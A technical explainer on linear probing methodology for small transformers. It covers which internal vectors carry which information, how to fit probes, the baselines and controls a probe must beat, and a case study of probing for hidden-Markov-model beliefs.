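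The model of Bietti and colleagues is different, because its heads have the full 128 dimensions. Its second value matrix is a random matrix that they never train, and it passes on practically everything in the stream, including the copied a. The filtering happens in the output matrix. Their ideal version of it is

$$W_{\text{out}} = \sum_{k} w_U(k)\,\big(W_{\text{val}}\, w_E(k)\big)^\top ,$$

where $w_U(k)$ is the direction that raises the score of token $k$. With 65 tokens, this matrix has a rank of at most 65, so it must discard at least 63 of the 128 dimensions. It responds strongly to b, whose vector comes straight from the embedding. The copied a reaches it in a nearly orthogonal direction and has almost no effect on the output.

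A probe before the output matrix should therefore find both b and a, while a probe after it should find mainly b. The matrix probably doesn't remove all of a, however. Random directions in 128 dimensions have inner products of around $1/\sqrt{128} \approx 0.09$ instead of zero, so some of a passes into many output directions, and a fitted probe could combine these small amounts. The trained matrix also retains some of its random starting values $W_0$. Bietti and colleagues show in a simplified setting that gradient descent produces a multiple of $W_0$ plus the learned associations. They point out that $W_0$ hardly changes the score of any particular token when $d$ is large. But a probe isn't limited to the directions the model uses for scores, so it could still find a in what $W_0$ passes on.

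The model adds up the outputs of all the heads in a layer. The head dimensions usually sum to $d$, such as 12 heads of 64 dimensions in a stream of 768. In that case, if the combined output matrix is invertible, the sum determines what every head contributed. Information is lost when heads write in the same directions. For example, if one head writes a copy of a token and another writes its exact negative, the two cancel out. A probe on the sum is a good test of whether the layer delivers some information, but finding which head delivers it requires probing each head separately.

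### Feed-forward outputs

In the example, $f^2_5$ holds the stored scores after a. If the layer stores the table, a probe for the stored distribution should succeed on $f^2_5$, but it could also succeed on any vector that identifies a. Comparing the layer's weights with the table is a more direct test of whether the layer stores it.

Context information can appear here too, because the layer's input at position 5 is $x^1_5 + h^2_5$, which already contains b. Bietti and colleagues suspect that their feed-forward layer came to use this information. Late in training, the layer drifted slightly from the pure bigram table, perhaps because the induction head's output helped it detect whether the current token was a trigger.

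A nonlinear feed-forward layer can also combine tokens in a way that attention can't. One example is the label that defeated every linear probe earlier, whether the current token equals the previous one. Suppose the stream holds the two tokens as two sets of four indicators, $u_k$ and $v_k$, each equal to 1 for the right token and 0 for the others. A feed-forward layer can then compute the label with one neuron per token:

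$$\sum_{k} \max(0,\; u_k + v_k - 1).$$

The sum is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. If the layer writes the sum in a separate direction, a linear probe on the feed-forward output gets every case right, even though the output contains no information that the input lacked.

Gibson and colleagues found a network that depends on this ability. When the network memorized its training chains, its second attention layer averaged over the whole sequence. With a linear code, averaging would lose the information about which token followed which. For example, "a b c d a" and "a c b d a" have the same tokens at positions 2 to 5 and the same set of predecessors, so the average of $x^1_t$ over those positions is the same for both. The first feed-forward layer prevents this by giving each pair, such as "b after a", its own code before the averaging. The average is then a task vector that identifies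 the chain.

If a probe fails to recover information from a feed-forward output, that is weak evidence that later layers lack the information, because the output is added to a residual stream that may already contain it. For example, the previous token could be missing from $f^1_t$ but still be available to layer 2 from $h^1_t$.

### The residual stream, layer by layer

The stream after a layer is the right vector for asking what the next layer can use, because the next layer reads the sum. It often holds the same token in more than one role. If the sequence ended in "a a", the stream after layer 1 would hold a both as the current token and as the previous one. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, describe vectors like this as sums of "fillers" (here tokens) bound to "roles":

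$$\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i ,$$

where $f_i \otimes r_i$ is the table of all products of an entry of $f_i$ with an entry of $r_i$. If the role vectors are linearly independent, there is a vector $u_j$ that gives 1 with role $j$ and 0 with all the others. Multiplying the sum by $u_j$ returns the filler in role $j$ alone. A linear probe for the previous token does much the same thing: it has to respond to a as the previous token and ignore a as the current one.

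The description fits some networks very well. Zhang and McCoy trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens, then replaced each network's encoding of a sequence with an approximation built only from fillers and roles. The networks still gave the right output 99.97 percent of the time on average. The fit was looser for sentences in large language models, where the approximation explained somewhat over 60 percent of the variance.

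The stream also has limited space. The four-token example needs only eight directions, four for the current token and four for the previous one. With 65 characters, the two roles need 130 directions, even before counting positions, which is more than the 128 dimensions that Bietti and colleagues used. The directions must then overlap slightly, so a probe has to separate the tokens despite some interference.

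When a probe succeeds on the residual stream, the information could have come from any earlier component. Probing the components separately narrows this down, but each output contains only what that component adds. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama3-8B, a model far larger than a toy, to detect whether a passage in the prompt contradicted what the model had memorized. At the last token of the prompt, accuracy on the stream peaked at about 90 percent around layer 14 and then fell slightly. After layer 14, probes on the attention and feed-forward outputs did clearly worse than probes on the stream. The later components probably added little new information about the conflict, while the stream still carried what earlier ones had written. Someone who probed only a late attention output could have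 wrongly concluded that the model no longer represented the conflict.

But a model can also delete information from the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues report signs that some heads and neurons do this by reading earlier content and writing its negative. So a probe that succeeds after layer 1 may fail after layer 2.

Probe accuracy can rise across layers without the model gaining information. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the stages in order. The component outputs determine the residual stream, and the stream determines the token probabilities, so a later stage can't contain information that an earlier one lacked. But the location of the information can change, and so can how easily a linear map can read it. Attention moves information between positions. For example, b is absent from $x^1_5$ and present in $h^2_5$, but it was already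 in the sequence. A feed-forward layer can only transform what its position already has. The equality label, for example, becomes linearly readable once a neuron has computed it.

The final stream $x^2_t$ contains every term a probe could use, and only the unembedding takes it as input. Apart from normalization, a next-token probe on this stream can find at most what the model's output layer could also use. The output probabilities are usually a better way to check whether the model predicts b. A previous-token probe on $x^2_5$ might still find the leftover d.

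### Keys and queries

The score that the induction head gives to position 2 is a product of a query from position 5 and a key from position 2:

$$(W_Q\, x^1_5)^\top (W_K\, x^1_2).$$

The key and query are linear functions of the stream at their own positions, so they can't contain information that the stream lacks, and they usually contain much less. In the example, the key at position 2 only has to encode the copied a, and the query at position 5 only has to encode the current a. Neither has to encode b, which passes through $W^2_V$ instead.

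Finding the copied a in the key is better evidence about matching than finding it in the stream, because the model uses keys only to compute attention scores. When the head works, the query for a is a kind of linear probe, because it gives high scores to keys with a copied a and low scores to the rest. If a fitted probe can't make this distinction but the head attends correctly, the fitting has probably gone wrong.

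The argument depends on how the model splits the score into two matrices. Bietti and colleagues fix $W_Q$ as the identity matrix in their simplified model, so the query at position 5 is the entire stream, including the copy of d. Finding d in that query would not show what the head matches.

### Position and normalization

The same label can have different meanings at different positions. If a researcher labels position 2 with the successor of a, a probe on the embedding will score perfectly, because that successor is b, the current token. At position 5, the same label requires retrieval. Using the previous token as the label avoids this problem and works at any position after the first.

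Most larger models normalize the stream before each component reads it. One common method divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, and layer normalization does the same after subtracting the mean of the vector's entries. As Liang and colleagues point out, both methods discard the vector's overall length, and layer normalization also discards the mean. Two streams that differ only by a factor of two become identical. This may hardly matter for a label with a few possible tokens, because dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which one is highest, as long as the probe has no bias term. For a numeric label, such as how often a pair has occurred, the length could encode part of the answer.

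To find out what the next component can read, it makes sense to probe after normalization. Probing before normalization is better for comparing components, because their outputs add up exactly to the residual stream only at that point.

### When one vector has two jobs

The stream at position 2 has to help predict what follows b, and it also has to keep a record of "b after a" for position 5 to read. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, argue that these two jobs compete. During training, the gradient through the computation at position $i$ splits into two parts:

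$$\nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i \;+\; \sum_{j > i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j ,$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$. The first part improves the prediction at position $i$, and the second makes the vectors there more useful to later positions.

To separate the jobs, they inserted an extra "predict" token after every input token. The model makes its predictions at the extra tokens, and later positions can attend to these only within a short window, so the input tokens must carry long-term information. Across five sizes from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, this lowered the loss by 0.042 to 0.068 nats (units based on natural logarithms) per token compared with a standard transformer. A control with the same extra computation but no separation improved less, and its loss was about 0.02 nats higher than the separated model's at every size. Most of these results come from single training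 runs, but the pattern supports the idea that the jobs compete.

Both streams in that design share the same weights, which makes it hard to tell what each one computes. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, used separate stacks of layers, or towers, for state and prediction. The state tower processes the input tokens. The prediction tower reads the state through attention and writes nothing back to it. Each prediction layer reads the state layer at the same depth in the Two-tower version, and the final state layer in the Sequential version. The models are much larger than toy models, with 11.5 million to 327 million parameters outside the embeddings, and Kim trained them on 20 billion tokens of web text.

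Kim fitted linear probes for the current, previous and next token at each layer, using positions up to 511 for training and positions 512 to 1,023 for testing. The labels were the 8,192 most common tokens plus a single label for all other tokens. A uniform guess would have a loss of about 9.0 nats, and guessing the previous token from the current one with bigram statistics has a loss of 5.24 nats.

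In the ordinary 12-layer transformer, the probe for the previous token had a loss of 2.16 nats at layer 10 and 3.98 at layer 12, so the typical probability it gave to the right token fell from about 12 percent to about 2 percent. Over the same layers, the stream became better at supporting next-token predictions. In Sequential with 12 layers per tower, the previous token stayed readable through the last layer of the state stream, where the probe's loss was 2.03. In the prediction stream, it gradually became harder to read, with the loss rising from 3.44 at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12.

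The last-layer losses, in nats, are below. For the separated models, the next-token losses come from the prediction stream and the previous-token losses from the state stream.

| Model | Next token, trained | Next token, untrained | Previous token, trained | Previous token, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 3.69 | 7.16 | 3.98 | 7.11 |
| Shared weights, extra tokens | 3.61 | 7.57 | 2.70 | 7.19 |
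| Two-tower, 12+12 layers | 3.52 | 7.56 | 2.93 | 7.09 |
| Sequential, 12+12 layers | 3.51 | 7.39 | 2.03 | 7.09 |

The untrained networks do worse than the bigram baseline because even the current token becomes harder to read as depth increases. A trained vector could therefore beat 7.1 by revealing only the current token. The transformer's 3.98 also beats 5.24, so its last layer still has some information about the previous token that the current token doesn't provide.

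The rise from 2.16 to 3.98 could mean that the last two layers deleted the information, stored it in a nonlinear form, or added so much else that the probe had trouble separating it. The probes also missed some information that was linearly available. At the last layer, the next-token probe had a loss of 3.69 nats, while the model's own unembedding averaged 2.87 on the validation text from the same kind of vector. The two figures come from different positions and label sets, so the gap only roughly indicates how much the probes missed.

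An ordinary transformer loses the previous token at the top because no later attention layer reads the output of layer 12, so keeping a record there for other positions would not lower the training loss. The same applies to $x^2_t$ in the two-layer example. A researcher looking for the previous token should probe the stream after layer 1, where the induction head uses it, before concluding anything from the final stream.

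The state stream also shows that later vectors can be easier to decode without containing anything new. Next-token probes on its last layer had losses of 4.8 to 5.1 nats across the separated models, close to the bigram baseline. The prediction tower gets all its context information from the state, but probes on the tower's last layer had losses of only about 3.5 to 3.7 nats. The tower collects state from many positions and turns it into a form that a linear map can use. Distant positions matter a good deal. When Kim let prediction read only the nearest 64 state positions, loss rose by 0.32 to 0.40 nats per token in the four main separated models.

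In the separated models, it was mostly the state heads that attended to previous tokens. The strongest state head put 71 to 89 percent of its weight there, compared with 17 to 39 percent for the strongest prediction head. Prediction heads did more of the matching. To check whether the models use the record of previous tokens, Kim switched off the three strongest previous-token heads in the state tower. This raised the loss by 0.095 to 0.202 nats on tokens that the model could have copied from an earlier pair. Switching off control heads that attended little to previous tokens raised it by only 0.007 to 0.020 nats. In the ordinary transformer, the increases were 0.300 and 0.018 nats.

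The damage was also fairly specific, 1.9 to 3.0 times as large for copyable tokens as for tokens in general. Stricter comparisons, with random heads and with heads that had similar attention statistics, gave mixed results. Only Sequential with 12 layers per tower passed all of them in both training runs. The probe results were more stable and held in both runs of a 327-million-parameter Sequential model, where the previous-token loss at the top of the state tower was 1.99 and 1.98 nats, compared with 7.24 without training.

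## Fitting the probe and the baselines it must beat

A linear probe takes seconds to fit to a small model and usually scores above chance. Interpreting that score requires knowing how the researcher split the data and what the same probe would have scored without a trained model's activations.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the model, run it on new sequences, and record the chosen vector at the chosen positions along with its label.
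2. Divide the sequences into three groups: one for fitting, one for choosing settings and one for the final score.
3. Standardize the vectors, so that each entry has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the fitting group.
4. Fit ridge regression if the label is a probability distribution or another set of numbers, and softmax regression if it is a category.
5. Choose the strength of the penalty on the second group.
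6. Score the probe on the third group.
7. Repeat all of this for each baseline.

A researcher can record the wrong hidden state without getting an error message. Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that for GPT-NeoX, a family of open transformers, the usual list of hidden states contains the residual stream before each layer, followed by the stream after the final normalization. The list omits the last layer's output before that normalization, so a researcher who mistakes the last entry for that output will probe the wrong vector.

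The train-test split must keep whole sequences together. In the trigger data, every later a in a sequence has the same successor, and vectors from one sequence resemble each other because attention averages over much of the same text. If a researcher splits the pooled positions at random, a probe can score well by matching test vectors to sequences from its training set. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, avoided this by holding out 256 whole sequences of 2,560. The leak isn't always serious. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, first split their data by query, although five queries shared each prompt. When they refitted one model's probes with whole prompts held out, the layers at which the labels became readable barely changed. With very short sequences, the researcher must also remove duplicates. Only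 1,024 five-token sequences exist over a, b, c and d, so a large sample would otherwise put identical sequences in different groups.

Ridge regression finds the $W$ and $b$ that minimize

$$\sum_i \lVert W h_i + b - y_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 ,$$

where $y_i$ is the target, for example (0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2), and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. If the penalty leaves $b$ alone, the four outputs always add up to one, but some can be negative, so the researcher has to clip and rescale them before treating them as probabilities. Softmax regression avoids this problem, and its labels can be whole distributions as well as categories. The choice also affects what the probe tests. Ridge regression works well when the probabilities are a linear function of the vector, and softmax regression when their logarithms are, up to a shared constant. A model that adds stored bigrams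 directly to its scores stores logarithms, which favors softmax regression there.

If $\lambda$ is too small, the probe fits chance patterns in the sample. The probe for 128-entry vectors and 65 tokens has 8,385 parameters, so it could fit a hundred examples perfectly and still fail on new ones. If $\lambda$ is too large, the probe misses information that the vector carries only weakly. Without standardizing, the penalty would fall hardest on entries with a small scale, because they need large weights.

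The layer is a setting too, so it should also be chosen using the second group. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon seemed to react to photographs of people, because the analysis tested many places in the scan without correcting for the number of tests. The paper repeats this mistake on purpose with BERT, a language model, using random weights. It tests many combinations of layer and direction for a correlation with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews. Some pass the usual 5 percent significance test, as about one in twenty would by chance.

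### What the scores measure

Suppose the label is the token that follows an ordinary a, drawn from the stored probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2. A probe that outputs exactly these numbers is perfect, but its accuracy is only 60 percent, because the best single guess is c. Its average loss is 1.09 nats. A probe that gives every token a probability of 0.25 has a loss of $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats. The difference, 0.30 nats, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

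$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_j p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{q_j}, \qquad \text{loss} = \text{entropy}(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ is the probe's output. A loss of 1.09 nats could therefore be excellent or poor, depending on the entropy of the label. KL divergence subtracts this entropy, but it requires the true distribution, which is usually known only for artificial data. A few overconfident mistakes can dominate either measure. If the probe gives a token a probability of 0.0001 when the true probability is 0.1, that token alone adds 0.69 nats to the KL divergence, more than twice the total penalty for the uniform guess.

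Accuracy depends heavily on how common each label is. Jiang probed models for the number of open brackets at each point in Python code, where only 7 of the 16 possible values occurred in 2,000 chunks of code. Plain accuracy and balanced accuracy, which gives every value equal weight, differed by as much as 0.55. Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident the probe is. For the token after "a", a probe that gave "c" a probability of 0.26 and each of the others slightly less would match the perfect probe's accuracy.

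For numeric targets, $R^2$ gives the share of the variation that the probe explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \hat{y}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar{y} \rVert^2},$$

with $\bar{y}$ the average target. A target that hardly varies makes it misleadingly low. If a probability is 0.30 in half the sequences and 0.32 in the rest, a probe that always outputs 0.31 is never off by more than 0.01, yet its $R^2$ is zero. It can also be misleadingly high. When most of the variation comes from the current token, a vector that contains only that token earns a high $R^2$.

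### A new probe at every layer and training step

To see when and where information appears, researchers fit a separate probe for each layer at several points in training. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) does this with sentences from an artificial grammar. A hidden symbol at the top expands into two or three symbols, each of these expands again, and a third round produces the tokens. Every level has eight possible symbols. The test sentences use only three-way expansions, so each has 27 tokens, and the model predicts the last token from the other 26.

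Parley probed for three of the hidden symbols: the parent of tokens 22 to 24, the parent of tokens 19 to 21, and the symbol that generates tokens 1 to 9. Each probe was a softmax regression fitted on 32,768 standardized residual stream vectors. The vectors came from the last token of its symbol's span, the first position where a left-to-right model has seen the whole span. Parley fitted a separate probe for each symbol at the embedding and each of the model's six layers, at four checkpoints, for a total of 84 probes.

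The model's loss fell in stages, and the hidden symbols became readable in the same order. At first the model used only the last few tokens and couldn't tell whether the final three came from a single three-way rule or only the last two belonged together. Parley's formula for this confusion gives a loss of about 1.21 nats, and about 0.69 once the model can rule out the two-token case. The loss fell to the lower level when the parent of tokens 22 to 24, which the model needs to rule out that case, became readable. The symbol for tokens 1 to 9 became readable last, and was fully readable only from about the middle layer onward.

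Because each point has a newly fitted probe, these curves show how well the best linear readout works there, but not whether a symbol keeps the same direction across layers or checkpoints. A model's entire code could rotate between two checkpoints without changing the curve. Testing for that requires applying an old probe to new vectors without refitting it. The early checkpoints are a useful control because the architecture and sentences stay the same, so only training can explain the later gains. The matching order is still weaker evidence that the model uses the symbols than an intervention would be.

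Parley also fitted probes for the final token itself, which amounts to removing the later layers and training a new output layer on what remains. In models trained on mixed two-way and three-way expansions, the probes' loss kept falling through the second half of the network, after the hidden symbols had become readable. At the earliest stage, when the model relied on the last few tokens, the loss stopped falling after the first few layers.

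### Control tasks, and linear against nonlinear probes

A probe can use its own weights to memorize labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this memorization in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks. For the control task, they assigned every word a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared, so "run" might always be labeled an adjective. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word from its vector and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the control labels.

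| Probe | Real labels (%) | Control labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, much narrower | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and by more than 21 points on the random ones, so its extra capacity went mostly into memorizing. Choosing the penalty to close the gap between fitting and test accuracy doesn't prevent this, because the test sentences contain the same words with the same random labels. Narrowing the hidden layer reliably helped, but dropout, which randomly switches off inputs or units during fitting, did not.

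Nonlinear probes are still useful when a linear probe fails. In Hewitt and Liang's second task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3 percent and a simpler probe reached 89.0. They concluded that some of the information was not available to the simpler probe. If a nonlinear probe also fails, it becomes more plausible that the information is missing. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained four-layer transformers to add three-digit numbers. Some models wrote the sum one digit at a time, units first. At the equals sign, linear probes on these models could read the units digit, but their accuracy on the tens and hundreds stayed near chance at every layer. Nonlinear probes, and probes designed for numbers arranged in a circle, gave similar results. In models that wrote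 the whole sum as one token, probes could read all three digits by the last layer.

Hewitt and Liang's control task works badly with a tiny vocabulary. Four token vectors in a large space are almost always linearly independent, so a linear probe can learn any assignment of labels to a, b, c and d. The same is true of 65 characters in 128 dimensions. Wherever the current token is cleanly readable, control accuracy will be 100 percent, so selectivity can't be positive for any label, even if a probe recovers the sequence-specific successor perfectly.

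### Shuffled labels and a stated threshold

Many researchers therefore use a different control, shuffling the labels across examples. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) permutes the labels of the fitting group and leaves the vectors and test labels unchanged. The probe then has no rule to learn, not even one based on the current token, so its test score should be near chance. A higher score suggests a leak between the fitting and test groups or an error in the code. But this control can't detect a probe that predicts the real labels from token identity, because shuffling destroys that relationship too. When each sequence supplies many positions, swapping whole lists of labels between sequences is better because it keeps the control labels as similar within a sequence as the real ones.

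Sesodia and colleagues measured selectivity by comparing each probe with a control probe trained on shuffled labels. Their prompts list the 16 arrows of a ring of numbered nodes in random order, then give a start node and a number of hops, and the model must name the node where the walk ends. They compared an ordinary 32-layer transformer with a looped one, which applies the same four layers eight times. At every layer, they trained a linear probe at the position just before the answer to predict the node reached after each hop. They counted a node as decodable when the probe's accuracy was at least 0.5 higher than the control probe's. Chance accuracy was 1 in 16, the control probes never exceeded 0.19, and probes on an untrained looped model stayed within 0.008 of chance.

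In one run of the looped model, the four nodes of a four-hop walk became decodable gradually, at layers 8, 11, 15 and 16. In an ordinary model that also solved the task, they became decodable only near the end, at layers 26, 28, 29 and 30.

These conclusions depend on the threshold. One run of another looped model, with two layers applied 16 times, answered 96 percent of four-hop questions correctly, but selectivity for its second and third nodes peaked at only 0.33 and 0.30. Those nodes count as decodable at a threshold of 0.25 but not at 0.5. In a second run of the same design, all four peaks were at least 0.95. A threshold makes it easier to compare a long series of layers, but the full curves show how close each label came to it.

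Probes could sometimes decode a node that the model was no longer using. In one run, the model's output layer never gave more than 10 percent probability to nodes that the walk had already passed, but probes could still read each of them fairly well for about two more loops. To test whether the model used the state near the answer, Sesodia and colleagues copied that state from a prompt with a different start node. In two of three runs, copying it after the second loop or later always made the model finish the other walk. In the third run, copying had this effect only from the sixth loop. A harder test copied the state from a prompt with a different ring, so that a correct continuation would combine both walks. That worked in only one of five runs, and in at most 19 percent of cases. So the state influences the answer, but it doesn't seem to be a simple record of the current node that later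 loops can apply to any ring.

### The untrained control

The untrained control repeats the whole procedure on the same architecture with random weights, to avoid crediting training with information that the input and architecture already supply. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports this control for a transformer trained to design molecules that chemists could make. Linear probes on its vectors for 32,054 molecules predicted chemical properties, but probes on an untrained copy came within 0.036 of every score. For drug-likeness, the trained model scored 0.586 and the untrained one 0.581. The probe scores barely reflected what the model had learned, even though only the trained version could produce good molecules.

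Besides a random network, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomizing one block at a time or using a partly trained checkpoint as a control. Randomizing the layers but keeping the trained embeddings would show whether the embeddings alone explain a score. Using several random networks makes sense, since a single one may be unusually good or bad.

Two vectors can give a probe equal accuracy while carrying different information. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a probe for parts of speech reached 96.6 percent accuracy on the second layer of ELMo and 96.3 on an untrained recurrent network. Accuracy on the control labels was 65.2 percent for ELMo and 75.7 for the untrained network, so selectivity was 31.4 and 20.6. They argue that word identity was harder to read from ELMo's second layer, so the probe there must have relied more on something ELMo had learned. The argument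 is plausible but indirect, because almost all of the difference in selectivity comes from the control labels, and a layer can make words harder to recognize without representing grammar any better.

Beating the untrained control isn't enough either. As Kim's untrained networks showed, a trained vector can win just by preserving the current token.

### The raw embedding and the last few tokens

A probe on the raw embedding guards against that mistake. For tasks with numeric inputs, the equivalent is a probe on the input itself. Guo and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on sequences of pairs $x_i, y_i$, where $y_i$ was a linear function of $\Phi(x_i)$ plus a little noise. $\Phi$ was a small, fixed neural network, and the linear function changed with each sequence. They probed each layer for $\Phi(x_i)$ and used the raw $x_i$ as layer 0. Part of such a transformation is often close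 to linear, so a probe can recover that part directly from $x_i$, and only the improvement over layer 0 is evidence of computation by the model. The probe error for $\Phi(x_i)$ fell through the lower layers and then rose again, while the probe error for the best prediction of $y_i$ kept falling. That fits a model that first computes $\Phi$ and then learns the linear function from the sequence.

For labels that concern the context, the embedding is too weak a baseline, and a probe on the last few tokens is stronger. Its input has one entry for each combination of position and token, set to 1 if that token is at that position and 0 otherwise. Four positions and six possible tokens give 24 entries. If this probe performs as well as the probe on the model's vector, there is no need to suppose that the model inferred anything hidden. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* applies the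 same idea to ordinary text, using short strings of characters as the input.

Some labels that sound abstract are easy to compute from visible tokens. Jiang's models tracked how many brackets were open, and a probe on a four-layer transformer predicted this number perfectly after the first layer. But the number is the count of opening brackets so far minus the count of closing ones, so a linear probe can recover it perfectly from any vector that contains both counts, whether or not the model represents which bracket matches which.

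The sequence-specific successor is harder for the token-history probe to predict. The five tokens "a b c d a" contain all the information needed, but a linear probe on separate token entries can't test whether the current a matches the earlier one. If a probe on the second attention output recovers b reliably and the token-history probe doesn't, the model must have combined the tokens.

### Markovian Circuit Tracing

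Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, applied most of these controls to one set of small models. The data come from hidden Markov models. At each step, the process is in one of four hidden states and produces one of six visible symbols, with probabilities that depend on the state. It then moves to a new state. The transition matrix $T$ holds the probabilities of these moves, with $T_{ij}$ the probability of going from state $i$ to state $j$:

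| Current state | Next is 1 | Next is 2 | Next is 3 | Next is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| State 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| State 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The three levels of observability all use this matrix. State 1 produces its most likely symbol 78 percent of the time in the easy version, 45 percent in the medium version, and 24 percent in the hard version, where every state produces every symbol fairly often.

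X trained two-layer transformers with 64-entry vectors and four attention heads per layer on 1,200 sequences of 40 symbols. Training stopped when a model's loss came within 0.02 nats of the best possible predictor's. All 15 models (five random seeds at each level) reached this threshold. The vectors came from a separate set of 800 sequences, with 60 percent used for fitting, 20 percent for choosing settings and 20 percent for the final scores.

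#### Beliefs

The model never sees the hidden state. The most it could infer is a belief, meaning the probability of each state given the symbols so far. An ideal observer updates its belief $b_t$ after seeing symbol $x_t$ by

$$b_{t+1}(j) = \frac{\sum_i b_t(i)\, E_{i x_t}\, T_{ij}}{\sum_i b_t(i)\, E_{i x_t}},$$

where $E_{ix}$ is the probability that state $i$ produces symbol $x$. Starting from equal beliefs, suppose the first symbol is state 1's favorite. The probability that the next state is state 1 is then 0.61 in the easy version and only 0.33 in the hard one. Without seeing any symbol it would be 0.26.

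X fitted ridge regression from a residual-stream vector to these beliefs. He then measured transition recovery, which doesn't require fitting a probe. He clustered the vectors into four groups with K-means and used labels from the fitting sequences to match the groups to the hidden states. On the test sequences, he counted how often one group followed another and compared the resulting table with $T$, averaging the KL divergence over the four rows. Lower KL is better in both tests.

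| Test | Vector or control | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, $R^2$ | trained | 0.925 | 0.849 | 0.777 |
| Beliefs, KL | trained | 0.0291 | 0.0246 | 0.0029 |
| | untrained | 0.0319 | 0.0247 | 0.0029 |
| | last four tokens | 0.0272 | 0.0114 | 0.0004 |
| Transitions, KL | trained | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| | untrained | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| | last four tokens | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |
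| | shuffled states | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |

Probes on untrained networks did about as well as probes on the trained models, and probes on the last four tokens did as well or better. The high $R^2$ values alone therefore don't show that the models learned to track beliefs, though they agree with earlier findings that trained transformers hold such beliefs in linear form. The process's distant past has little effect on its current state, so a few recent symbols determine most of the belief. When each symbol is weak evidence, the belief is also close to a sum of small adjustments, which a linear probe on the tokens can compute. The trained models must have used something like a belief to predict so well, but the probe results don't separate what the models computed from what was already available in the input.

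The best level also depends on the score used. The hard version has the lowest $R^2$ but also by far the lowest KL, because beliefs there hardly move, so even small errors are large relative to the variation. A classifier for the actual hidden state had accuracies of 0.551, 0.512 and 0.370 at the three levels, just below the ideal observer's 0.557, 0.517 and 0.380. But $T$ puts the process in state 3 about 37 percent of the time in the long run, so always guessing state 3 would do about as well as the classifier at the hard level.

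#### Transitions

Transition recovery separates trained from untrained networks only at the medium level. At the easy level, the trained models clearly beat the shuffled control, with a KL of 0.114 against 0.379, but they differed from untrained networks by only 0.006, which could easily be chance. With clear symbols, even random weights produce vectors that fall into groups by recent symbol, and those groups largely match the states. At the medium level, training lowered the KL from 0.271 to 0.221, with an improvement in all five seeds. Recovery failed at the hard level, where the trained models scored 0.360, about the same as the 0.37 that a table with 0.25 in every entry would score.

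Beating the four-token control means little in this test, because the control scored worse than shuffled states. The same tokens gave excellent belief probes because ridge regression can learn how to weight each token. K-means has no labels, so it groups the token patterns by overall similarity, which need not match the hidden states.

X also checked whether knowing the previous group helped predict the next one on the test sequences. Knowing the previous group lowered the loss by 0.104 nats in the easy version, 0.032 in the medium and almost nothing in the hard. Also knowing the group before that lowered it by a further 0.011, 0.005 and nothing, respectively. The groups therefore behave roughly like states of a Markov chain in the easy and medium versions.

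#### Swaps and forcing

X used two interventions to test whether the groups matter to the model's predictions. In an activation swap, he replaced a vector with one from another sequence, in either the same group or a different one, and measured how much the output distribution changed. In state forcing, he replaced the vector at position 12 with the average vector of a chosen group. He then measured how far the model's prediction was from the symbol probabilities of the corresponding hidden state.

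| Intervention | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap within the same group, change in output | 0.0087 | 0.0073 | 0.0010 |
| Swap with a different group, change in output | 0.2356 | 0.0795 | 0.0030 |
| Forcing: distance from target, no intervention | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
| Forcing: distance, right group's average | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
| Forcing: distance, wrong group's average | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

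At the easy and medium levels, swaps between groups changed the output far more than swaps within a group, and forcing worked only with the right group's average vector. At the hard level, the right and wrong averages moved the output closer to the target equally well, probably because an average vector produces an average prediction and all four targets are close to the average.

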